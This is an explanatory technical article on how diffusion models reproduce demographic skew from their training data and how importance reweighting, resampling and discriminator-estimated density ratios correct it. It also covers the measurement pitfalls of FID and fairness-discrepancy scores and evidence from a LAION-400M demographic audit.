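# Correcting demographic skew when training diffusion models: importance reweighting and data rebalancing

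## How diffusion models learn proportions, and what importance weights change

A diffusion model, such as the text-to-image generator Stable Diffusion, is a neural network that generates images by removing noise in many small steps. It imitates its training images, including how often each kind occurs, so if nine in ten of the training faces look male, roughly nine in ten of the generated faces will too. Some methods correct this demographic skew by changing which images the model trains on or how much each image counts during training. A group here is a demographic category as a viewer or classifier perceives it in an image. The usual example is perceived gender, which may not match how the person identifies.

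The *skewed dataset* is the large training set whose group proportions differ from the ones the developer wants, and p_bias is the distribution it was drawn from. The *target distribution*, p_data, is the one the developer wants the model to learn. Someone has to choose this target, although papers usually call it "unbiased". Choi, Grover and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in a footnote to *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision* that a dataset free of all bias may not exist.

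### Noising, the score and the denoising loss

Training takes a clean image x_0 from the dataset, picks a noise level t between 0 (clean) and T (pure noise), and mixes the image with Gaussian noise ε, a separate random number for each pixel value:

x_t = √α_t · x_0 + √(1 − α_t) · ε

The number α_t falls from 1 towards 0 as t rises. At low noise levels the picture looks grainy, and near T it is no longer visible.

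From such noised images the network learns the *score*, written ∇ log p_t(x_t): the gradient of the log density of noised images. The density is high where images are common, so the score at a noised image is the direction in which a small change makes it more probable fastest. Nobody can compute this directly, because nobody has a formula for the density of photographs. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, credit the way round the problem to Vincent (2011). Once the clean image x_0 is fixed, the density of x_t is an ordinary Gaussian, and its gradient is simply −ε/√(1 − α_t), the added noise with its sign flipped and its size rescaled. The *denoising loss* is the squared error against that value:

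L(θ) = E[ λ(t) · ‖ s_θ(x_t, t) − ∇ log p(x_t | x_0) ‖² ]

Here s_θ is the network's output, θ stands for its adjustable parameters, and λ(t) is the weight on each noise level. E is the average over clean images, noise levels and draws of noise.

Many different clean images could have produced the same x_t, and each gives a different target. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of those targets, and Lai and colleagues show that this average equals the true score of the noised data. Many implementations have the network predict ε instead, which differs from the score only by a scale factor.

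To generate an image, a sampler starts from pure noise and runs the process backwards from T to 0, using the learned score to remove a little noise at each step.

### Where the proportions come in

Nothing in the loss mentions groups. The proportions enter through the average over possible clean images.

Take a dataset with 90% of its images from group A and 10% from group B. Noising treats all images alike, so at every noise level the noised dataset is still 90% noised A and 10% noised B. Now consider a noised image so indistinct that either group could equally well have produced it. In training, nine out of ten such images came from A, so the best prediction is 0.9 times the direction towards A plus 0.1 times the direction towards B. With balanced data it would be half and half. In general, if γ is the share of B, p_A and p_B are the noised densities of the two groups and s_A and s_B are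 their scores,

score = [ (1 − γ) p_A · s_A + γ p_B · s_B ] / [ (1 − γ) p_A + γ p_B ]

A sampler that follows this score from pure noise ends in A about nine times in ten.

If the groups do not overlap at all, p_B is zero wherever p_A is positive, so γ cancels from the formula and the score is the same whatever the groups' proportions. *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026) discusses this blindness of score matching to proportions, which can leave them wrong at any noise level where the groups stay disconnected. Clean images of clearly distinct groups come close to this case.

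Diffusion models can still get the proportions right, and Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity*. Training covers many noise levels, and at intermediate levels the groups overlap enough for the score to depend on γ. They tested this on compressed versions of handwritten ones and eights, with ones making up 40%. The share of ones among the generated digits had a relative error of only 1%. When they changed the noise schedule, the rule that sets α_t, to make the loss ten times less sensitive to the proportions, the error rose to 31%, though the digits looked about as good as before. Their proof that a small loss guarantees accurate proportions covers only mixtures of Gaussians, so for photographs the evidence is experimental.

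*Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one such experiment, which trained diffusion models without text prompts on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrity faces with 40 yes/no labels each. The researchers ran the same classifier on 10,000 generated images and on held-out real ones, then compared how often each attribute appeared. For clear-cut attributes such as "Male", the average gap fell to 0.71 percentage points. For graded attributes such as "Young" or "Smiling", it never went below 3.25 points. The researchers link the larger gap to the classifier, whose cut-off for these attributes falls where many images lie, so a slight shift in the images flips many labels.

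A well-trained model without prompts therefore reproduces the skew of its data almost unchanged. However, *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025) raised and lowered the skew of trained models by changing only the sampling settings.

### The importance-weighting identity

Suppose the developer has the 90/10 dataset and wants a 50/50 model. The loss to minimise is an average over the target distribution, from which the developer has no large sample. Write ℓ(x) for the denoising loss on a clean image x, averaged over noise levels and draws of noise. Then

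E_target[ℓ(x)] = ∫ p_data(x) · ℓ(x) dx

= ∫ p_bias(x) · [p_data(x) / p_bias(x)] · ℓ(x) dx

= E_skewed[w(x) · ℓ(x)], with w(x) = p_data(x) / p_bias(x)

The second line only multiplies and divides by p_bias. The ratio w(x) is called the *density ratio*, or the *importance weight* when it multiplies each image's loss. Kim, Na and colleagues (2024) write out this identity for the denoising loss in *Training Unbiased Diffusion Models from Biased Dataset*. The left-hand side is the ordinary loss on target data, so a network that minimises the right-hand side learns the target's score at every noise level, even though most of its training images come from group A.

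Choi and colleagues trace importance weighting to Horvitz and Thompson (1952), who wrote about sampling from a finite population. They applied it to generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images while a second tries to tell them from real ones. Earlier work on weighted GANs used weights supplied for at least part of the training data, whereas Choi and colleagues estimated theirs from unlabelled images. Kim and colleagues then applied the method to diffusion models, mainly as a baseline for their own variant, in which the weights change with the noise level.

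### The 90/10 example in numbers

If the images within each group have the same distribution in the skewed dataset and in the target, and no image could belong to both groups, then an image's weight is its group's target share divided by its group's share in the dataset. This is 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.556 for an image from A and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for an image from B. The mean weight is 0.9 × 0.556 + 0.1 × 5 ≈ 1, so the loss keeps its overall scale.

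For the indistinct noised image described earlier, the weights change the coefficient of the direction towards A from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.556 = 0.5, and that of the direction towards B from 0.1 to 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The network therefore learns the same score it would have learned from balanced data.

Real groups overlap somewhat, and where they do, the weights take values in between. Kim and colleagues use a toy example with two round clouds of points centred at (−2, −2) and (2, 2), mixed 90/10 in the skewed data and 50/50 in the target. The weights are close to 0.556 deep inside the majority cloud and close to 5 deep inside the minority cloud. At the midpoint both clouds are equally dense, so the skewed and target mixtures have the same density and the weight is 1.

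Unequal weights cost precision. The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same variance as the weighted set, and the usual formula is (Σw)² / Σw². As a fraction of the dataset, the example gives 1 / (0.9 × 0.556² + 0.1 × 5²) = 1/2.78 = 0.36. A hundred thousand images do the work of 36,000. For a 50/50 target the fraction is 4f(1 − f), where f is the share of the smaller group, and it drops quickly as the skew gets worse:

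| Split in the skewed dataset | Weights (larger group, smaller group) | Effective sample size | Data left after cutting the larger group down to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 | 0.625, 2.5 | 64% | 40% |
| 90/10 | 0.556, 5 | 36% | 20% |
| 99/1 | 0.505, 50 | 4% | 2% |

Even these figures are too optimistic for the smaller group, because they are averages over the whole target and reweighting the 10,000 images of B doesn't add new ones. Choi and colleagues note that in their own results the groups are better balanced, but other features of the images vary less because the additional minority images derive from fewer examples.

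### Weighting and resampling

A developer can also leave the loss unweighted and change how often each image is sampled, either by repeating images from B or by dropping images from A. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) shows that the two approaches have the same expected loss. Weighting makes the total contribution 0.9 × 0.556 for group A and 0.1 × 5 for group B, which is half each. Resampling draws half of the images from each group and weights them equally. The expected gradient, which determines the average training step, is therefore also the same.

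Individual steps differ much more. Under weighting, images from B appear rarely, and each one's gradient is multiplied by five. In An and colleagues' variance formula, each group's term is multiplied by its target share squared, divided by its share in the data. This coefficient is 0.278 for A and 2.5 for B. The sum, 2.78, is the reciprocal of the 36% above. Under resampling, both coefficients are 0.5.

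The extra variance can make training unstable. For a toy problem with a single parameter, An and colleagues calculate how large the training steps can be before the parameter drifts away from the right answer. For 90/10 data and a target very close to 50/50, their conditions give a step-size limit of about 0.4 under weighting and 2 under resampling. It is unclear how far this carries over to large image models. Choi and colleagues considered the same risk but did not see the added variance in their GAN experiments.

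### What the identity needs

The skewed dataset must include every kind of image that the target contains. Where p_data is positive and p_bias is zero, the ratio has no finite value and the derivation fails. Weights can make rare images count for more, but they cannot supply missing ones. If the images of group B include nobody over sixty, the network cannot learn what older people in that group look like, whatever the weights. Choi and colleagues assume that the two distributions cover the same images, and leave partial overlap to future work. In a finite dataset, coverage is a matter of degree. A dozen pictures of some subgroup technically meet the condition, but a weight of 50 on each will mostly push the network to fit those dozen pictures closely.

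The weights must also be accurate, because the network learns a distribution proportional to ŵ(x) · p_bias(x), where ŵ is the estimated weight, even if that differs from the target. If the weight for group B is estimated as 3 instead of 5, the two groups contribute 0.5 and 0.3, and the model learns a 62.5/37.5 split. The mean weight is then 0.8. A mean far from 1 is a warning that the weights are wrong, but a mean of 1 is only weak evidence that they are right, since errors can cancel.

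With accurate group labels and a chosen target, each group's weight is its target proportion divided by its proportion in the training data. Without labels, the developer has to estimate the weights, for instance with a discriminator, a classifier trained to distinguish the skewed dataset from a small reference dataset drawn from the target. Any error in the estimated weights directly skews the generated proportions.

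### Measuring the result

Researchers mostly judge a correction by two numbers. The more common is the *Fréchet Inception Distance* (FID), which *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) still describes as a standard tool. An image-recognition network called Inception turns every image into a list of features. The evaluator fits one Gaussian to the features of the real images and another to those of the generated images, then computes the distance between them. In the notation of *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (2022),

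FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

where μ_r and μ_g are the mean features of the real and generated images, Σ_r and Σ_g are their covariance matrices, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. Lower is better.

FID can detect demographic skew only if the real images follow the target proportions. For this reason, Kim and colleagues compare 50,000 generated images with an entire unbiased dataset, and Choi and colleagues built balanced versions of CelebA. Even then, FID is much less sensitive to mild skew than to severe skew. Let D be the distance between the mean features of the two groups. A model that generates the groups at 90/10 misses the balanced mean by 0.4 D, which adds 0.16 D² to the first term of FID. A model at 60/40 adds only 0.01 D², which an ordinary difference in image quality can easily hide. Choi and colleagues warn that FID may give a better score to a model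 with little or no correction because it trained on more data and its images look slightly better. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) makes the more general objection that FID combines quality and diversity in one number, so a better FID does not show which of the two improved.

FID's Gaussian fit is another weakness, especially for data made up of groups. *FLD+* (2024) describes a mixture of four Gaussians that FID cannot distinguish from a single Gaussian with the same overall mean and covariance. FID also depends on the number of images used. *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (2019) found that the resulting error varies between generators, and *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) notes that it can reverse their ranking. Small differences in FID are therefore somewhat suspect.

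The other number measures proportions directly. Choi and colleagues define the *fairness discrepancy* as

f = ‖ E_target[p(u | x)] − E_generated[p(u | x)] ‖

where p(u | x) is a classifier's probability that image x belongs to group u. Averaged over many images, these probabilities estimate the group shares, so f is the distance between the shares in the target and the shares in the output. A model stuck at 90/10 with a 50/50 target scores √(0.4² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.57 if both shares enter the calculation, and a perfectly balanced one scores 0. Image quality does not enter at all, and neither does variety within a group. A generator that produced one and the same face from group B half of the time could score 0.

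The measure also depends on the classifier's accuracy. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, paid people to label about 9,000 generated faces from each of two GANs and compared the true shares with the classifiers' estimates. A gender classifier with about 97% accuracy still gave an estimate that was off by 4.98% of the true share. If 90% of the images show group A and the classifier is right 97% of the time for both groups, the estimated share is 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.03 = 87.6%, so the model looks fairer than it is. If the classifier is right 99% of the time for A but 95% for B, the estimated share of A is 52% when the true split is even. Teo and colleagues reduced the 4.98% error to 0.62% by correcting for the classifier's known error rates. They also calculate that some published improvements, including one of 2.35% for the weighting method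 of Choi and colleagues, are smaller than the measurement error they found in the same kind of set-up.

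## Demographic skew in web image data and how much of it reaches the model

The 90/10 split used so far was an assumption. Web images come with captions but without group labels, so for a long time researchers could only estimate the real split in the web data behind text-to-image models from small samples. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled the people in an entire dataset. LAION-400M is a public list of links to about 400 million web images, together with their alt texts, the short descriptions that web pages attach to pictures. Some of the links no longer work, so the researchers used the 375.7 million image-text pairs they had downloaded by September 2022.

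### Finding and labelling the people

An object detector drew 276.8 million boxes around people. The researchers set its confidence threshold low because they preferred false detections to missed people. A person then checked 200 images and found that 82.5% were correct, 10% had a box around something that wasn't a person, and 7.5% lacked a box for someone. The researchers dropped every box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels become unreliable at that size. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.

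To label these, they had three vision-language models sort a sample of 3 million boxes into "female", "male", "mixed" and "unclear". They kept 100,000 boxes, nearly all with unanimous labels, and trained a classifier on most of them. For race and ethnicity, they used seven categories plus "unclear". They began with images whose captions contained related countries or terms, so that both the caption and the person's appearance supported each label.

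The classifiers matched 97.2% of the held-out gender labels and 87.4% of the held-out race/ethnicity labels. Both figures overstate accuracy because the held-out boxes also came from the sets on which the models agreed, which leave out many hard cases. On two other datasets with human labels, the gender classifier scored 95% and 90%.

Two people also labelled 648 of the images independently. The researchers measured agreement on race and ethnicity with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It averaged 0.638 between the classifier and the people, and 0.654 between the two people, so the classifier agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. Most disagreements were among the White, Latino and Middle Eastern categories, or between East Asian and Southeast Asian. A better classifier would not help much here, because people do not agree on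 the right answer.

The gender labels are more reliable. The classifier and the annotators never assigned opposite genders to the same person. When most of a person was hidden, the classifier sometimes guessed from clothing where the annotators chose "unclear".

Counts for the small groups are rough because even a low error rate on a large group can inflate them. White people fill about 28% of the boxes, so if the classifier mislabelled one in twenty of them as Latino, it would add 1.4 percentage points to the Latino share, which is small to begin with. Such errors would also distort any importance weights computed from these labels.

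### The skew in the dataset

About 42% of the boxes show men, 35% show women, and the rest are mixed or unclear. Among boxes with a clear gender, the split is roughly 55/45, far milder than 90/10. By the formula in the previous section, reweighting to 50/50 would reduce the effective sample size by only about 1%.

Race and ethnicity are much more skewed. The White group is about four times the size of the next largest, Black. More than half of the boxes are labeled "unclear", and White people make up over half of the rest. Accepting only confident predictions increased the White share.

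Overall shares hide larger differences between contexts. Girrbach and colleagues took 63 words related to crime, collected the images whose captions contained them, and compared each group's share with its share in the whole dataset:

| Group | Change in share among images with crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
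| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

The changes are relative, so +206% means that the Middle Eastern share roughly tripled. Captions also differed in sentiment. Among those that an automatic score did not class as neutral, 33% of captions for men were negative, compared with 21% for women and 40% for Middle Eastern people. A dataset could be perfectly balanced overall and still contain all of these associations.

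### Testing whether the skew carries over

The labels made it possible to compare the skew around individual words in the data with the skew in generated images. Girrbach and colleagues did this for gender in four steps:

1. They compiled 3,710 words for people from two earlier lists, including occupations, social roles and adjectives, and used those that appeared at least 100 times in LAION-400M.
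2. For each word, they found the captions containing it, kept those whose images showed only women or only men, and calculated the share showing women.
3. They prompted Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 with "A picture of a" followed by the word. They kept images with exactly one person whose gender a vision-language model could label, and continued until they had 100 such images or had generated 500. They then calculated the female share again.
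4. They fitted a straight line that predicts the second share from the first.

The fit had an R² of 0.64 for version 1.1 and 0.63 for version 1.4, so the female share in the data accounts for a little under two-thirds of the variation between words in the female share of the generated images. Curved fits raised R² by only one to three percentage points. The researchers found similar values for several versions of CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text.

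R² measures how closely the points fit a straight line, so the 64% is not the share of the skew that the data cause. If a model doubled each word's distance from an even split, turning 60% female into 70% and 30% into 10%, it would exaggerate every imbalance, but the points would still lie on a straight line and R² would be 1. R² would also be 1 if the model generated 20 percentage points fewer women for every word. These errors would change the slope or height of the line, but R² does not depend on either.

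The fit also does not establish causation, since the researchers did not change the data and retrain the model. Stable Diffusion processes prompts with a text encoder, a separate network that turns words into numbers. This encoder came from a version of CLIP whose training data are not public. If the encoder already associates "nurse" with women, the generated nurses could look female even if the image data were balanced. The dataset is also a stand-in for the actual training data, since both versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on subsets of LAION-5B, a larger collection that the researchers expected to be similar.

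The remaining third is equally hard to interpret. Some of it is noise, because a share estimated from 100 images has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. Some may still come from the data indirectly. A word can pick up an association from words that often appear beside it, even if its own images are balanced, and a direct count misses this.

The test was inconclusive for race and ethnicity. Too few of the words appeared with people who were not White, so the researchers could not estimate the skew around each word. They suggest controlled experiments with rebalanced data instead.

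### Do models exaggerate the skew?

Many reports of amplification compare generated images with the workforce. In *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), women make up 48% of scientists in US labour statistics but only 1–18% of the scientists that recent generators produce. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) covers 75 professions and finds that image generators exaggerate male stereotypes, while female ones stay close to the labour statistics. These comparisons matter to anyone who uses the images, but they do not show whether the model added to the skew of its training data. As Roos and colleagues point out, a model that exactly matched the proportions in its data would also look biased if the data differed from the workforce.

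The standard comparison with training data is now a few years old. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied 62 occupations in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. They sampled 500 training images per occupation and generated 500 more for each of four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". For each occupation they calculated

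amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T is the percentage in the training images. If 25% of the engineers in the data are women but only 10% of the generated ones are, amplification is 40 − 25 = 15 points. The average for version 1.4 was 12.57 points.

Much of this came from the choice of training images. About 60% of the captions mentioned gender, and they did so more often when the person's gender was unusual for the job: 68% of the images of female mechanics had captions with gender words, against 30% for male mechanics. A prompt that says only "mechanic" resembles the captions without gender words, and fewer of those show women. Seshadri and colleagues therefore narrowed the comparison in several ways:

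| Training images | Prompts | Average amplification, version 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Random captions naming the occupation | Four short prompts | 12.57 points |
| Random captions without gender words | Four short prompts | 8.66 |
| Captions worded most like the prompts | Four short prompts | 6.76 |
| Captions worded most like the prompts, without gender words | Four short prompts | 4.35 |
| Random captions naming the occupation | The captions themselves | 0.68 |
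| Random captions without gender words | The captions themselves | 2.05 |

The 0.68 figure understates what the model adds, because many of those captions state the person's gender, and with such captions the model matched the training image 98% of the time. The 2.05 figure is a better estimate of what the model adds when text and data match. With ordinary prompts, about a third of the original gap remains, though this varies with the wording. The gap is 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of".

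This is good evidence that Stable Diffusion mostly copied the skew of the relevant part of its data. But users do write short prompts, and the images they get are more skewed than the full set of training images for the occupation. A developer who balanced all images of mechanics would not necessarily balance the output for "a photo of a mechanic", because that output depends most on the images with similar captions.

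### Depth, guidance and sampling

More recent experiments found amplification that does not depend on captions. Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias*, trained models without prompts on the CelebA faces, which are 58.3% female. They varied the number of encoding blocks, the stages in which the network compresses an image into a more abstract form. Of 10,000 generated faces, 59.7% looked female with two blocks, 62.8% with four and 71.2% with six. A two-block model with about as many parameters as the six-block one stayed at 59.2%, which suggests that the increase came from depth rather than size.

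They attribute the effect to deeper networks blurring nearby training examples together, so that the blurred region produces mostly the majority group. This explanation rests on an analogy with nearest-neighbour classification and is less convincing than the measurements. The size of the effect is also surprising, because the models Zhang and colleagues trained on CelebA reproduced clear-cut attributes almost exactly. Depth can clearly matter, but a 13-point increase is not typical of every well-trained model.

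Even balanced training data do not guarantee balanced output. In *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?*, Khilar (2026) examined models trained on CIFAR-10, which has equal numbers of small images in ten classes such as horses and trucks. A widely used model generated some classes roughly 10–15% more or less often than it should have. A coarse sampler with 256 random steps about doubled the error, while 512 steps reduced it. An older model did worse, with frogs making up 19% of its images instead of 10%. Khilar cites similar findings for gender and race in models trained on balanced sets of faces.

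The minority's images can also be harder to learn. In *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics*, Nicoletti, Ma and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified model trained on mixtures of Gaussians. They found that a very rare class takes shape later in the generation process than a common one. However, the order in which the model learned the classes during training depended mainly on how varied each class was, with more varied classes learned first. The researchers checked their findings on small pictures of clothing. If the findings carry over to photographs, equal numbers of images would not ensure that a model learns all groups equally well.

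For text-to-image models, the setting with the clearest effect is *guidance*, which makes images follow the prompt more closely. At each step the network predicts the score twice, with and without the prompt, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

guided score = s(x_t) + w · [ s(x_t | prompt) − s(x_t) ]

At w = 1 this is simply the score with the prompt. Users usually choose a higher value, and this can change the proportions of groups as well as the match to the prompt. Let u be the ratio of men to women without a prompt, and c the ratio with the prompt at w = 1. If all images within a group fit the prompt equally well, the distribution that guidance aims for has the ratio

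u · (c / u)^w

Suppose the model generates men and women equally often without a prompt, but 60% men for "a lawyer". Then u = 1 and c = 1.5. At w = 4 the ratio of men to women is 1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1, or 84% men. Now suppose the lawyers have been balanced, so that c = 1, but the model generates 60% women without a prompt. At w = 4 the lawyers become 77% male. If both ratios are 1, guidance doesn't change them. Real samplers follow this formula only loosely, but it shows why balancing a prompt at one value of w may not be enough.

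Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, measured how the female share for 33 occupations changed with the guidance scale w. On FLUX.2, a recent text-to-image model, the share for an occupation varied by 15.9 percentage points on average as they changed w from 1 to 5. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, after fine-tuning for fairness at one guidance setting, the share still varied by 19.3 points across the settings they tried.

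Their results also suggest why male stereotypes grow more than female ones. In FLUX.2, guidance increased the majority's share in 96% of tests with mostly male occupations, but in only 40% of those with mostly female ones. The researchers attribute this difference to the images the model makes without a prompt, which lean female. Guidance pushes the output away from those images, and therefore towards men. When they shifted the prediction without a prompt towards men, the difference between male and female amplification shrank.

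Roos and colleagues likewise found that stronger guidance increases skew, and that weak guidance with few sampling steps can bring it below the level in the data. The number of steps also had its own effect. For "A portrait photo of a lawyer" in Stable Diffusion 2.1, the share of images matching the male stereotype rose with the number of steps, ranging from 94.9% to 98.7%. An automatic image-quality score levelled off early while the skew kept growing. Khilar found the opposite, with more steps bringing the proportions closer to the data. The two studies used different samplers and datasets, and more steps do not seem to reduce skew as a general rule.

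### How much a data-level fix could reach

For a model without prompts, correcting the data should remove most of the skew. If the 10% error on CIFAR-10 carried over to two balanced groups, the model would generate them at about 55/45. If the split had started at 90/10, the correction would have removed 35 of the 40 points of imbalance. It would remove less in a network that amplifies skew as much as the deepest one on CelebA.

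Skew in text-to-image models is harder to break down, but the FLUX.2 figures allow a rough estimate. At the worst guidance setting for each occupation, the female share was on average 44.3 points away from 50%. Changing the guidance moved the share by 15.9 points on average, so an average gap of at least 28.4 points remained at the best setting. Nearly two-thirds of the worst-case skew therefore does not depend on guidance.

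Fixing the data might not remove all of that. Some of it comes from the text encoder, which *LightFair* (2025) names as a key source of skew in Stable Diffusion. Developers train the encoder separately, so reweighting the image generator's data does not change it. But the formula above implies that data balanced both for the prompt and overall would also prevent some of the drift under guidance. Two-thirds is only a reasonable guess for gender.

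Later training can undo part of the correction. Many developers tune their models with reward models, networks trained to predict which images people prefer. In *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025), training CLIP on one set of human preferences changed its gender score from −0.07, a slight bias towards images of women, to +0.60, a strong bias towards images of men. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) started with images of people from particular groups, paired them with prompts that did not mention race or gender, and adjusted the generator's starting noise to raise the reward. With two common reward models, more than 80% of the images that had originally shown Black people were then labelled as White by a classifier. This tested which images the reward models score highly, and ordinary tuning may have a weaker effect. But a developer who balances the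 training data and then tunes with such a reward would still have to measure the proportions again.

A rough estimate like the one for gender isn't yet possible for race and ethnicity. The LAION-400M audit found a larger skew in race and ethnicity than in gender, but those labels are less certain and the transfer test had too few examples to be conclusive.

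## Estimating weights by comparing the data with a small reference set

If group labels are as uncertain as those for race and ethnicity in LAION-400M, weights computed from them will be uncertain too. Choi and colleagues avoid group labels by using a small reference dataset. They have in mind the kind of data that the World Bank or a biotech firm collects, which is carefully made representative but would be too expensive to collect for millions of images. A discriminator compares this set with the skewed dataset, and its output shows which images in the skewed dataset are overrepresented and which are underrepresented.

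### From a classifier to a weight

Label every reference image 1 and every skewed image 0, and train the discriminator to guess the label. Let c(x) be the probability it gives that image x is a reference image, and let π be the fraction of its training examples that come from the reference set. By Bayes' rule, the ideal output is

c(x) = π · p_data(x) / [ π · p_data(x) + (1 − π) · p_bias(x) ]

Dividing c(x) by 1 − c(x) cancels the denominator and leaves the density ratio times a constant:

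c(x) / [1 − c(x)] = [π / (1 − π)] · p_data(x) / p_bias(x)

The importance weight is therefore

w(x) = γ · c(x) / [1 − c(x)], with γ = (1 − π) / π

The factor γ corrects for how often the discriminator is trained on images from each dataset. Suppose the skewed dataset is ten times as large as the reference set and every image is used equally often, so that γ = 10. With a 90/10 skew and a 50/50 target, the discriminator's ideal output is about 5% for the larger group and 33% for the smaller one. Both are below one half, and a discriminator could be right ten times in eleven by assigning every image to the skewed dataset. Choi and colleagues encountered this problem and solved it by drawing half of every batch from each dataset. Then γ is 1, the ideal outputs are 0.357 and 0.833, and the formula again gives weights of 0.556 and 5.

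Even an ideal discriminator is never close to certain which dataset an image came from, because most images in the skewed dataset could also have appeared in the reference set. The only evidence is that the image's demographic group is more common in one dataset than in the other.

The full method has three steps:

1. Train the discriminator on equal numbers of reference and skewed images.
2. Compute a weight for every skewed image, and give every reference image a weight of 1, because it already comes from the target.
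3. Pool the two datasets and train the generator on random batches, multiplying each image's loss by its weight.

The weights do not change during the third step, so the generator inherits any mistakes the discriminator made.

### The assumption about images within a group

Choi and colleagues also prove a theorem that helps to check the discriminator. As in the 90/10 example, it assumes that images within a group have the same distribution in both datasets and that no image could belong to two groups, so each group has a single density ratio. If b is the group's share in the skewed dataset divided by its share in the target, the ideal output is

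c*(x) = 1 / (γb + 1)

This also fixes the lowest average loss that any discriminator can reach. The loss is the cross-entropy, the average of −ln(probability given to the correct label). For a 90/10 skew, a 50/50 target and γ = 1, the minimum is

−½ (0.5 ln 0.357 + 0.5 ln 0.833) − ½ (0.9 ln 0.643 + 0.1 ln 0.167) = 0.591

The first bracket covers images from the reference set, and the second covers images from the skewed dataset. The calculation uses only the group shares, so a developer who knows roughly what they are can check the discriminator without labelling each image.

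This assumption is strong. Suppose the reference photographs come from a careful survey with plain backgrounds and even lighting, while the skewed ones come from the web. The discriminator will learn to tell the two sets apart by their backgrounds long before it learns to use a slight difference in how common one group is. Its weights will then be higher for web images that look like survey photographs. This is mathematically correct, because the survey photographs define the target, but few developers want a model that favours plain backgrounds. Choi and colleagues took both datasets from CelebA, so this problem did not arise in their experiments.

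### Results with GANs

The experiments used three skewed datasets. Women made up 90% of the faces in one and 80% in another, and the reference set was evenly split between women and men. The third dataset combined gender with hair colour: 43.7% women without black hair, 6.3% women with it, 41.5% men without it and 8.5% men with it. Its reference set had equal shares of all four groups. Women and men each make up half of this third dataset, so its skew is almost entirely in hair colour.

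Choi and colleagues used BigGAN, a GAN, to generate images of 64 × 64 pixels. They compared their weights with equal weighting of the pooled data. They also trained a conditional model on images labelled by source dataset, then gave it the reference set's label when generating. Training on the reference set alone produced no recognisable faces. The reference set was 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% as large as the skewed one. In the table, the changes in fairness discrepancy are averages over these sizes, while the discriminator losses are for the largest reference set.

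| Skewed dataset | Lowest possible loss | Loss reached | Discrepancy compared with equal weighting | Discrepancy compared with conditional model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% women | 0.591 | 0.605 | −49.3% | −25.0% |
| 80% women | 0.642 | 0.650 | −23.9% | −12.2% |
| Gender and black hair | 0.619 | 0.654 | −32.5% | −4.4% |

In one sample of 100 faces from the weighted model for the 90% dataset, a classifier counted 52 women and 48 men. The images looked slightly worse than those from equal weighting. A sample for the four-group dataset was less even, with 37 women without black hair and 20 to 22 people in each of the other groups.

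Choi and colleagues describe the discriminator's losses as very close to the optimum, which is fair for gender. But even a discriminator that answers 50% for every image has a loss close to the optimum, at ln 2, or 0.693. The trained discriminator closed 86% of the gap between that loss and the optimum with 90% women, but only 53% with four groups, which may be why weighting barely beat the conditional model in the four-group case.

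These losses also come from the easiest case, where the reference set is as large as the skewed dataset. A developer with that much representative data would have little need for the skewed data. In *Fair Generative Models via Transfer Learning*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) ran the code of Choi and colleagues with smaller reference sets and a skewed dataset that was again 90% women. As the reference set shrank from 25% to 2.5% of the size of the skewed dataset, the discrepancy rose from 0.090 to 0.246. For two groups, this is roughly a change from 56/44 to 67/33. FID also got worse, rising from 19.2 to 25.8.

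A small reference set also has unavoidable sampling error. If a developer draws 500 images at random from a 50/50 target, the share of women in the sample has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. A group that makes up 2% of the target will appear about ten times, give or take three, so even a perfect analysis of the sample could easily get that group's weight wrong by a third. Sampling error cannot explain the 67/33 split, however, because the reference set in that experiment was balanced by design.

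### Fixed weighting in diffusion models

Kim and colleagues applied the method to diffusion models by multiplying each clean image's denoising loss by its estimated weight. They call this IW-DSM. It is a *fixed weighting* because an image keeps the same weight at every noise level.

In practice they also wanted to train on the reference images, so they treated the training data as an even mixture of the two distributions. The weight for this mixture is the target density divided by the average of the two densities:

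p_data / [½ (p_bias + p_data)] = 2w / (1 + w) = 2c

Every image, from either dataset, then gets twice the discriminator's output as its weight. For a dataset with 80% women and a 50/50 target, the correct weights are 0.77 for women and 1.43 for men. No weight can exceed 2, which helps keep training stable. However, if the discriminator correctly identifies which dataset every image came from, with full confidence, images from the skewed dataset get a weight of 0 and reference images get a weight of 2, so the model trains on the reference set alone.

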